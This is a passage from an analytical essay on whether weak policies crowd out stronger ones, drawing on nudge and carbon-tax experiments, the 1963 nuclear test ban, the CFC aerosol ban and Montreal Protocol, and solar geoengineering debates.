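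Werfel also tested whether people oppose government action more when they feel morally good about themselves, but the result was inconclusive. He found that people who ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. This is hard to explain by a sense of progress or of having done one's part, because an opinion about recycling neither makes progress on the problem nor contributes to it. The sense of having done one's part also fits poorly with the nudge experiments, in which nobody had saved any energy.

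### Studies that found less, or the opposite

The most recent large test, *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025), found no effect. In the first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated ten ways of cutting emissions. Some saw eight individual changes and two government policies, others saw the reverse, and a control group saw five of each. The second experiment, with about 625 people from the general Australian public, was designed to maximise the chance of finding an effect. Participants saw only individual actions, only government policies, or a science quiz, and all the actions and policies concerned energy.

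In both countries, people strongly supported government policies whichever list they had seen. They considered the government more responsible than individuals, saw little conflict between individual action and government policy, and thought that individual action could only partly replace policy. The second experiment had about 200 people in each group. That gave it a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the pooled effect from the nudge experiments, but it would probably have missed an effect half that size.

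Ghasemi and colleagues were following up *Costly Distractions* (2023), in which Hagmann, Liao and colleagues reported five experiments with the opposite result. After seeing a list of individual solutions to problems in climate, personal finance or health, people proposed more individual solutions of their own, held individuals more responsible and rated government policies as less effective. Some of this may be imitation, since people who have just read eight examples of one kind of solution are likely to think of another.

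*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) also found a loss of support, in an experiment that surveyed 1,846 New Zealand owners of "lifestyle blocks", small rural properties kept mainly for the way of life. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some owners first read about how important it was for individuals to save energy and reduce waste. This lowered their support for climate policy, such as higher fuel prices, more than their support for pest control to protect wildlife. The effect was stronger among people who worried a lot about climate change. Similarly, Werfel's recycling question had its largest effect on those who said they cared most about the environment. If this pattern is real, weak measures reduce support for a strong one among some of the people most likely to favour it.

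Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what people think about while remembering their good deeds. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, recalling past actions lowered support for a carbon tax at first. When people considered how those actions fitted their values, the effect disappeared and even reversed, which would be a stepping-stone effect. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that Americans who learned about solar geoengineering became more likely to support a carbon tax, the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

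Ghasemi and colleagues cite two more null results, both about people's actual habits. Lacroix and colleagues (2022) found that people who took environmental action in their own lives were no less supportive of collective action or policy. Carrico and colleagues (2018) found that people who had cut down on red meat for environmental reasons were just as likely to donate to an environmental organisation, and reported more concern about the climate.

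The results probably differ partly because participants were given different tasks. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered the nudge as an alternative to the tax, while Ghasemi and colleagues only asked people to read and rate a list. People may lose interest in a strong measure when a weak one looks like a way to avoid it, but not merely because they have heard of the weak one. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that these effects are often small and aren't inevitable, which is consistent with the later null results.

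### Does attention to individuals displace reform?

Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, argue more broadly that too much attention to individuals has led public policy astray. They distinguish the "i-frame", which treats problems such as obesity, addiction and climate change as matters of individual choice, to be solved by helping people choose better, from the "s-frame", which looks at the system of laws, taxes and markets in which people choose. They argue that behavioural scientists who work on individual behaviour should consider how their work affects the chances of reforming that system. In *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand That Keeps Individuals Guilty*, a summary of their later book, they also blame companies for persuading people that society's problems are their own fault.

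A small measure can displace a stronger one because attention is limited. A minister who spends the year on better energy bills may not get round to a carbon tax, even if she doesn't oppose it. *Costly Distractions* is the closest experimental test of this mechanism. The first nudge experiments are weaker evidence for it because all participants read about both policies before choosing, so those who could choose the nudge were no more distracted by it than those who couldn't.

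*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Chater and Loewenstein's article in 2023 with 33 commentaries. One reply, which Ghasemi and colleagues attribute to Brownstein, Kelly and Madva among others, is that individual choices and reform help each other. When people change what they buy, their neighbours learn what is normal, companies adjust what they sell, and politicians see what voters want. According to a student summary in *UROP Proceedings 2022-23*, Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on nudges, has also challenged the idea that crowding out extends beyond climate policy. The results on Social Security are some evidence against him, though they come from the same researchers as the climate results.

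Surveys of the public can settle only part of this argument. They can show whether voters lose interest in a carbon tax, but not whether a government department or university would have worked on one if it had spent less time on nudges.

### Telling people what a weak measure can't do

The nudge experiments suggest a simple remedy: telling people how little the weak measure does. Ho's advice was to "set realistic expectations" so that governments could use nudges without undermining stronger policies. Collman proposed much the same for AI debate research. The evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one experiment, in which the drop in support that the remedy was meant to reverse was only borderline significant, and people decided on the tax soon after reading the facts.

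Raimi recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal, which should make people less likely to feel that they have finished. Proposing the tax before the nudge may also help a government that wants both, because people who decided on the tax first supported both policies in large numbers.

Someone has to be willing to use these remedies. A company that started a voluntary programme to avoid a law has no reason to advertise how little the programme achieves, so activists or officials would have to do it.

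### From stated support to a lost law

No tax depended on participants' answers in these experiments. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein accept that they can't know how lawmaking would change the effect, but note that officials respond to public opinion. Outside a survey, people also hear from campaigners and lobbyists, who might weaken the effect or emphasize the nudge far more than any experiment did. Most people probably pay little attention to how their electricity company chooses a default plan.

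Even a large and lasting fall in support may not change whether a measure passes. In a referendum, the fall from 76% to 59% among policy school graduates would still have left the tax with a majority, while the fall from 61% to 43% would have defeated it. A tax that began with 45% support would have lost with or without the nudge.

The chance of a law, *q*, can therefore fall by much more or much less than support does. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions ten times as much as a nudge, and that the nudge would add nothing once the tax was in place. If the tax has a 30% chance of passing without the nudge, the nudge does harm overall only if it lowers that chance to below about 22%. If the tax has a 10% chance, the nudge does no overall harm even if it rules the tax out, because its own benefit exactly offsets the loss. Carbon taxes were still rare when the nudge experiments were published,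 so 10% may be more realistic for many countries.

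## Two treaties that began weak: nuclear tests and the ozone layer

Governments followed two weak treaties with stronger agreements, but much sooner in one case than in the other. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop some kinds of nuclear test, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests took another 33 years. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within five years they had agreed to stop using them almost entirely.

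### A ban with an exception underground

A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive dust, called fallout, over a very large area. By 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in American wheat and milk. The three nuclear powers paused their tests in November 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.

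The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, countries could still test underground if no radioactive debris left their own territory. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* gives the yearly counts:

| Year | US, air or water | US, underground | Soviet, air or water | Soviet, underground | World total |
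|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 71 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 76 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 79 |

The treaty's direct effect was large. The three signatories had set off 457 nuclear explosions in the air or under water, and they never set off another in either place. France and China didn't sign, and together carried out 69 more atmospheric tests by 1980. Underground tests release very little fallout if the ground contains the explosion, though the United Nations notes that tests that vent to the surface can release a lot. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) call the treaty a significant public health success. They cite a tentative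 US government estimate that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

But the treaty was weak compared with the full ban that many campaigners had wanted. They had wanted one partly because it would slow the development of new weapons and make it harder for other countries to build their own.

### Did it end the pressure for a full ban?

The American campaign against testing faded soon after the treaty. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but just 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded (Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984). The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

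The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in 1963 that "peace has broken out". Seven years later, in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the campaign against nuclear testing had succeeded by frightening parents about the milk their children drank, and that support "evaporated" once the milk was safe. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement, similarly writes in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, that fewer people pressed governments to stop testing once fallout was no longer a major worry.

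The public was not necessarily fooled, because fallout was a danger in itself and the treaty removed most of it. People who had joined the campaign because of fallout could reasonably stop, leaving the smaller number who had joined because of the arms race. Boyer thinks the treaties of the period gave a misleading appearance of progress, but he also grants that relations between the superpowers had improved and that war may have become less likely.

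He gives several other reasons for the decline, including enthusiasm for nuclear power, confidence in deterrence and, above all, the Vietnam War. In a 1969 poll, 63% of Americans named Vietnam as one of the country's main problems and 2% named nuclear war. The war is a poor explanation for the collapse of the Student Peace Union, which came before the major escalation in Vietnam in February 1965. But a student group in Wisconsin had already dropped the issue of nuclear weapons and taken up Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, within weeks of the treaty's ratification.

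Outside the United States, protest kept growing for a while. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013) reports that about 200,000 people in 13 countries joined antinuclear Easter marches in 1962, and half a million in 20 countries by 1964. If the treaty had satisfied people, those marches should have shrunk. The treaty probably weakened the campaign against testing, especially in the United States, but the wider movement lasted longer and its collapse had other causes too.

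Wittner writes in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Peace Magazine) that antinuclear protest revived in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own from August 1985 to February 1987, but the United States carried out 17 tests in 1985 and 14 in each of the next two years. The American government didn't accept a full ban even with the revived protest and the Soviet pause, which makes it harder to believe that fading protest was the main reason there was no such ban in the 1960s.

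### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Burr and Montford think that opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have doomed this one. The Chiefs set out their position in the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They would support the treaty with four safeguards:

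- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

The Chiefs worried most that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West, and that the United States and its allies would then put less effort into defence. Like the campaigners, they were warning about complacency, but they thought the strong measure being neglected would be military strength. The safeguards were meant to prevent that complacency.

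President Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders on 10 September. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later, 80 to 19. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that Kennedy's support for the safeguards may have won over the Chiefs, but at "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* quotes his account.

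### Why did testing continue?

Critics of the treaty often say that it increased testing. Stone reported 98 American tests in the 18 years before it and 210 in the seven years after. He used official counts of announced tests, which he suspected were too low. Later figures show 349 American tests up to the end of 1963 and 275 from 1964 to 1969. Boyer says that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. This is true, but the earlier period includes nearly three years when only France tested. From 1964 to 1968 the United States averaged about 46 tests a year, compared with 77 in 1958 and 96 in 1962.

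The United States was also already testing underground before the treaty, with 57 underground tests in 1962, and the number stayed roughly the same afterward. The Soviet Union did move its tests underground, from one in 1962 to 18 in 1966, but it gave up far more tests in the air than it added below ground.

These counts don't suggest much risk compensation, which would require that removing the fallout led governments to test more, or more dangerously. It may have done so less obviously, since tests that don't contaminate milk provoke little public opposition, and Burr and Montford write that the treaty made underground testing routine. Without the exception for underground tests, public anger might have forced governments to test less. But the simplest reading of the American figures is that a programme already in progress continued, and that the Chiefs obtained a promise that it would.

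The promise still mattered, because the number of tests is a poor measure of what the military learned from them. In 1963 it was unclear how useful underground tests would be. By 1971 a senior Pentagon official was crediting them with much of the effectiveness of two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, which could each carry several warheads aimed at different targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The safeguards also kept the laboratories funded and staffed, which preserved a group of people with good reason to oppose a full ban.

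### From 1963 to the comprehensive treaty

A 1974 treaty, another partial step, limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't approve it until 1990. Governments carried out more than 1,400 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, nearly all underground.

The end of the Cold War brought faster progress. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. In 1991, members of the 1963 treaty tried to amend it into a full ban, which St. Louis Public Radio (2013) describes as leading to the later negotiations. This is some evidence that the partial treaty was a stepping stone, though a very slow one. Wittner goes further, arguing that the treaty showed arms control was possible and so opened the way to later agreements that helped cut the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,500. Those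 agreements did follow the treaty, but relations between the superpowers also changed in many other ways that may have contributed to the cuts.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and prohibits every nuclear explosion. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, lists it as still not in force as of October 2025 because nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which was withdrawn in 2023. The treaty has nevertheless helped to make testing rare. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

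### Could governments have agreed on a full ban in 1963?

If negotiators could have agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1963, the partial treaty may have led to three decades of avoidable testing. Otherwise it did little harm at the time, however much it calmed the public. Historians can't know what would have happened without the treaty, so they have to judge from how close the negotiators came to a comprehensive ban.

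The dispute was mainly about inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air but could less easily tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960 and was asking for seven by February 1963, while the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, and the remaining gap of two or three inspections a year looks small enough to close.

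The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, not just how many there would be, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, disliked having inspectors at all. He later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Even if the Soviets had agreed, Kennedy would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty ending tests that the Joint Chiefs considered essential. In May 1963, according to the IAEA, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of a *partial* ban, which was the easier treaty to pass, but they were only about half the number needed to approve one.

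A full ban in 1963 therefore seems unlikely, though not impossible. American officials had been too pessimistic about telling tests from earthquakes, and with better information they might have asked for fewer inspections. If a full ban was unlikely, Shah's point about feasibility applies, and the partial treaty sacrificed little that year. It is harder to know whether a full ban would have become more likely over the next decade if fallout had continued to frighten people.

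### The ban on spray cans

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Companies used these chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, which had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

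The ban cost manufacturers little, because they could use hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper than CFCs, or replace the spray can with a pump or a roll-on stick. It was also weak, because it didn't cover other uses of CFCs. As those uses grew, world production of the two main CFCs rose again, and by 1987 it was near its 1974 peak.

Further controls stalled for several years after 1978, possibly because of the ban. Spray cans were the most visible use, so people who had stopped buying them could easily have thought the problem was solved. The same feeling of having done enough seemed to lower support for a carbon tax in some of the survey experiments.

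The timing leaves room for other explanations. In 1980, two years after the ban, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses, so regulators hadn't lost interest. CFC producers and users organised to oppose the proposal, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, let it lapse. Estimates of the damage were also falling. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but lowered this to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The lower estimates would have reduced the urgency even without the ban.

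The ban may also have helped later, because it showed that companies could replace CFCs in one large market without much trouble. It also gave the United States a reason to want similar rules elsewhere, since American companies already faced a restriction that most of their foreign competitors did not. The ban probably reduced public attention for a few years, but there is little sign that it prevented a stronger measure.

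### How half became all

In May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica*, which reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole". Negotiations over CFCs had already begun, and in September 1987 they produced the Montreal Protocol. The United States first asked for cuts of up to 95%, but the European Community wanted much less, and they settled on 50%.

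| Agreement | What richer countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze use at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Stop by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Stop by the start of 1996 |

Developing countries had about ten more years to comply, and in London richer countries created a fund to help them pay. The London and Copenhagen agreements also added chemicals to the list. Every country has since joined the protocol. According to a scientific assessment published in 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

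### Why one treaty grew and the other stalled

Climate policy researchers call their theory of such cases *policy sequencing*. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that governments can start with popular measures, such as subsidies for solar power, and bring in carbon prices later. The subsidies make clean energy cheaper and create companies that gain from stricter rules. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, argue more generally that an early policy helps if it removes an obstacle to a later one, such as high cost or organised opposition. The theory doesn't imply that every weak measure will lead to a strong one. The two treaties differed in at least four ways that could have made later strengthening more or less likely.

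One difference is that the Montreal Protocol required governments to reassess its limits in light of new scientific evidence at least every four years, beginning in 1990. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision bound every member without further ratification. The 1963 treaty had no regular review, and each of the three original members could veto an amendment. A review might not have been enough, though. Seismologists became much better at detecting underground tests, partly because of the fourth safeguard, but governments kept testing.

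Cheap substitutes also helped. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it could develop replacements for the remaining uses in about five years if there was a market for them, and the protocol guaranteed that market. Nuclear testing had no substitute in 1963, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. In 1993 Congress set up a programme to maintain US nuclear weapons without testing, and two years later President Clinton endorsed a complete ban. This sequence is consistent with the idea that substitutes make stronger treaties easier to accept, although the end of the Cold War could also explain it.

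The harm that remained after the Montreal Protocol was much easier to see than what remained after the 1963 treaty. The ozone hole kept appearing every spring, whereas the 1963 treaty removed the fallout and left an arms race that most people never saw. CFC policy before and after 1985 is a useful comparison because the chemicals and companies were largely the same. Efforts to go beyond the aerosol ban stalled while the evidence for ozone loss came mainly from computer models, and succeeded within a few years of scientists measuring the loss.

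Some CFC makers came to gain from stricter rules. DuPont could sell the replacements at a higher price, and smaller competitors would have trouble developing their own. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that this shaped DuPont's decision to support a ban. If so, the company was slow to see the advantage. It was still refusing to stop production in early March 1988, and changed its mind only later that month, after a large scientific review found that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, gained from the weak test ban, because the safeguards promised them money and underground tests, both of which a full ban threatened.

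All four differences favored the ozone treaty, so we can't tell from two cases which mattered most. A fifth difference is that each superpower thought nuclear testing gave it an advantage over an enemy, and feared what the enemy might learn by cheating. Cheating on the ozone treaty raised no similar military fear. This difference alone might explain why the nuclear treaty stalled, regardless of its review clause.

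The safeguards suggest that it is worth checking who benefits from the concessions that get a weak measure passed. The ozone negotiators persuaded reluctant governments by offering extra time and money, which helped them give up CFCs. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by promising to continue nuclear testing underground, although the campaigners wanted to stop it.

### What would have happened without the weak treaty?

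The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence for stepping stones than it looks, because here too it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced results from flights into the ozone hole that strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs. The review that changed DuPont's mind came less than six months later. If the talks had failed, governments might have met again in 1988, with better evidence and more frightened voters, and agreed on a complete phase-out straight away.

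Without the protocol, governments might also have spent years arguing about who should go first. By 1988 they had already agreed under it on which chemicals to count, how to treat poorer countries and how to change the limits, so they could respond to the new evidence directly with stricter rules. Companies were already working on substitutes because they expected to need them. The protocol therefore probably brought the phase-out forward, but perhaps only by a few years.

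Without a partial treaty, nuclear tests would probably have produced more fallout, at least for a time. Some campaigners might have been willing to accept that if continued fear of contaminated milk would eventually have led to a full ban, but this pressure would have depended on the contamination continuing. In 1962, the last full year before the treaty, governments set off 117 nuclear explosions in the air or under water. Anyone who thinks it would have been better to hold out for a full ban has to count the illness and deaths that each further year of such tests would have caused.

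## Solar geoengineering and the will to cut emissions

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Nobody has yet used it on a large scale, but people who argue about it face a choice similar to that of campaigners against nuclear tests, who had to weigh protection from fallout against the hope of a full ban. Critics fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will make people less willing to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Risk compensation and opportunity cost are harder to separate here than in road safety or arms control, because both lead to more carbon dioxide in the air.

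### What it treats and what it leaves alone

Most research on solar geoengineering is about stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles, or gases that form them, high into the atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the planet cooled by about 0.5°C, as the economist Daron Acemoglu notes in *Climate Change vs. Techno-Utopia*. The particles typically stay up for only 12 to 18 months (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so someone would have to keep replacing them.

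Spraying would be faster and cheaper than cutting emissions, but it wouldn't remove any carbon dioxide, which would keep making the oceans more acidic. Experts who contributed to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing for the UK Parliament, said spraying could never solve climate change by itself. That makes it a weak measure compared with the strong one, a policy that forces deep cuts in emissions, such as a high carbon tax.

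If a war or sabotage stopped the spraying, the hidden warming would return very quickly. The Conversation's *Time is running out on climate change, but geoengineering has dangers* describes this danger, known as *termination shock*. The shock would be bigger if people had emitted more carbon dioxide in the meantime, so if geoengineering weakens emission cuts, it also becomes more dangerous to stop.

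### One worry, several names

The worry that solar geoengineering could weaken the will to cut emissions is usually called moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* suggests that people might see geoengineering as an insurance policy. But insurance only moves a loss to someone else, whereas geoengineering is meant to reduce the loss. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, point out that often no higher authority shields people from the consequences, and that "risk compensation" is often the better term. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* also calls "moral hazard" a misnomer, but prefers "crowding out".

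Another name is *mitigation deterrence*, where "mitigation" means cutting emissions. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, define it as the prospect that people will cut emissions less, or later, because someone has introduced or is considering another way to deal with climate change. The word "considering" is important because talk alone could weaken emission cuts years before any cooling happens, or even if none ever does. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, a 2024 overview, uses "displacement" instead because "deterrence" implies that someone is making a threat.

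Some moral hazard in the strict sense is also possible, because people who emit more today could leave later generations to keep up the spraying and bear the loss if it fails.

### Counting each tonne once

Acemoglu makes both arguments together. He writes that if people believe in geoengineering, governments will keep postponing carbon taxes and consumers will have little incentive to reduce their own emissions. Risk compensation occurs if a family buys a bigger car because warming seems less dangerous, even when a carbon tax is as likely as before. The opportunity cost is a lower chance that parliament passes the tax, which can arise even if everyone drives as before.

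Risk compensation and opportunity cost both add carbon dioxide, so it's easy to count the same tonne twice. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year, and a carbon tax would cut this to 60 million. Parliament is about to pass the tax but drops it because geoengineering seems to make it unnecessary. Households and companies also feel safer and emit 5 million tonnes more than they otherwise would. The country now emits 105 million tonnes instead of 60 million. Of the extra 45 million, 40 million are an opportunity cost, because the tax would have prevented them, and 5 million are risk compensation. Someone who attributed all 45 million to people feeling safer, and then added 40 million for the lost tax, would count 85 million extra tonnes instead of 45 million.

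The same rule applies when the tax becomes less likely but is still possible. If its chance falls from 50% to 30%, the expected opportunity cost is 20% of 40 million tonnes, or 8 million. If people also emit 5 million tonnes more with or without the tax, expected emissions rise by 13 million tonnes in total.

Some decisions could count as either risk compensation or opportunity cost. A government that approves a coal mine because it is less worried about warming is compensating if the strong measure is a carbon tax, but if the strong measure is a ban on new mines, the approval is part of the opportunity cost. So we have to name the strong measure before counting. Collman's five-step chain treats failing to act as a risky act, so it would put all 45 million tonnes under risk compensation. That works as long as we don't count the lost tax again as an opportunity cost.

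### When cutting less makes sense

In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, Lin drew on studies of insurance, risk compensation and psychology, and thought it likely that geoengineering would undermine other climate efforts. Reynolds (2014), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard*, was much less worried. He found the general evidence on moral hazard and risk compensation inconclusive, and thought the early evidence on geoengineering suggested, if anything, that it would strengthen other efforts. He also argued that cutting emissions less could be a net benefit if geoengineering was a useful substitute. In theory, people might even cut emissions more, because a world with less climate damage would be richer and could afford to. He concluded that if climate policy aims to reduce climate risk, concern about moral hazard is no reason to restrict research.

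A simple example illustrates his point about substitutes. Suppose the planet will warm by 3 degrees if nobody cuts emissions. Let the damage be the square of the warming people experience, and let the cost of cutting emissions be the square of the warming that the cuts prevent. Geoengineering can offset 1 degree of warming at no cost.

| Case | Degrees prevented by cuts | Degrees hidden | Degrees people experience | Damage plus cost |
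|---|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Geoengineering, same cuts | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Geoengineering, smaller cuts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Smaller cuts, but geoengineering never comes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 |

With geoengineering, the best policy is to cut emissions enough to prevent 1 degree of warming instead of 1.5, because the last cuts are expensive and there is less damage left for them to avoid. Emissions are higher, but people are better off. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) finds much the same in a more detailed economic model, where geoengineering that is certain to continue lowers the best level for a carbon tax and raises emissions. So smaller emission cuts don't by themselves show that geoengineering has done harm.

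But smaller cuts are sensible only if the technology arrives and keeps working. In the last row, people cut less because they expect geoengineering, never get it, and end up worse off than if nobody had thought of it. Suddenly stopping geoengineering could be worse still, because people and ecosystems would have less time to adapt. If a sudden stop tripled the damage in the last row, the total would be 13, and a chance of more than about 23% that this would happen would make geoengineering with smaller cuts worse than no geoengineering.

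The example also leaves out ocean acidification. Smaller cuts save only 0.5 compared with keeping the original cuts, so they aren't worthwhile if the extra carbon dioxide does more than 0.5 of harm in the oceans. That harm would have to exceed 2.5 for geoengineering to be worse than no geoengineering.

Countries would also have to be cutting emissions by about the right amount already. If their cuts prevent only 0.5 degrees, the best level with geoengineering is still twice that, so geoengineering gives them no reason to do less. This is probably closer to the real situation, since global emissions haven't fallen in line with climate goals. Foreign Policy's *The Hazard of Environmental Morality* (2018) grants that geoengineering would reduce emission cuts in a fully rational world, but adds that the world is "far from rational". Even if geoengineering did lead countries to cut less, it could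 still do more good than harm. In the example, countries whose cuts prevent only 0.5 degrees have a total of 6.5 without geoengineering. If it works, their total is 4.0 even if they stop cutting entirely.

Supporters of geoengineering usually argue, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), that it would provide "breathing space" in which countries could cut emissions much faster. *The Geoengineering Put* argues that, by lowering the price of carbon, geoengineering also lowers the reward for inventing the clean technologies that the extra time was meant for. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might not solve this, because they would have to remove new emissions as well as old ones, and they also lower the carbon price.

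### McLaren's defence of the worry

Duncan McLaren has argued that solar geoengineering's possible effect on the will to cut emissions is a serious concern. His paper with Markusson and Tyfield sets out when smaller emissions cuts would do harm. The paper is mainly about removing carbon dioxide from the air, but it starts from the debate on solar geoengineering.

They argue that harm is more likely the more people overestimate how well the new technology can replace emission cuts. Collman similarly worries that AI debate would lower perceived risk more than actual risk. If people in the example believed that geoengineering could hide all 3 degrees, they would make no cuts. If it then hid only half a degree, the total would be 6.25, compared with 4.5 without geoengineering.

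Harm is also more likely when climate policy has broad goals. Besides limiting warming, cutting emissions can reduce deaths from air pollution and create jobs, and international agreements assign more responsibility to richer countries. Someone who looks only at temperature will overestimate how many of these goals geoengineering meets. Even if it controls the temperature well, it may shift burdens onto people who had no say in the decision.

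Reynolds also thought the worry had some basis. He identified three ways that smaller emissions cuts could do harm, and policies to reduce that harm. He and McLaren disagree more about how likely the harm is, and how far better information would help, than about whether it is possible.

### Offsets for ten euros

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) gave 658 Germans €10 each, which participants could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 each. Each offset paid a project elsewhere to prevent 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Before deciding, everyone read about climate change. Some also read about aerosol injection and its risks, while others read a longer text about climate change, in case the amount of reading mattered.

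| What people read | People | Average offsets bought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 243 | 4.00 |
| Climate change and aerosol injection | 211 | 4.59 |
| A longer text on climate change | 204 | 4.22 |

These averages do not differ significantly. But after adjusting for other factors, such as education and whether people felt a moral duty to help, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about aerosols led people to buy about 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant increase.

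The increase is less certain than the absence of a large fall. People answered some of the questions used in the adjustment after reading the text, which may have changed their answers and so biased the estimate. Merk and colleagues also excluded nearly half of those who finished, mostly for going too fast to have read the material or for answering "don't know" to an important question. But the simple averages for the first two groups, with their margins of error, are compatible with anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more, so if these people were compensating, they did so only slightly.

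Risk compensation should be strongest among people who think the technology works, but they didn't buy fewer offsets either. After reading about aerosol injection, 42% said they were more alarmed about climate change and 3% less alarmed. Even those who were no more alarmed bought more offsets, so Merk and colleagues thought people might buy them to make aerosol injection less likely.

### Surveys and a Facebook experiment

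Buying fewer offsets after learning about geoengineering would be risk compensation. Researchers have to ask about policy to find an opportunity cost. In a mock referendum, Cherry and colleagues found that learning about geoengineering made Americans more likely to support a carbon tax. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) tested both effects in a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. It measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links and support for a carbon tax, and found no significant change in any of them.

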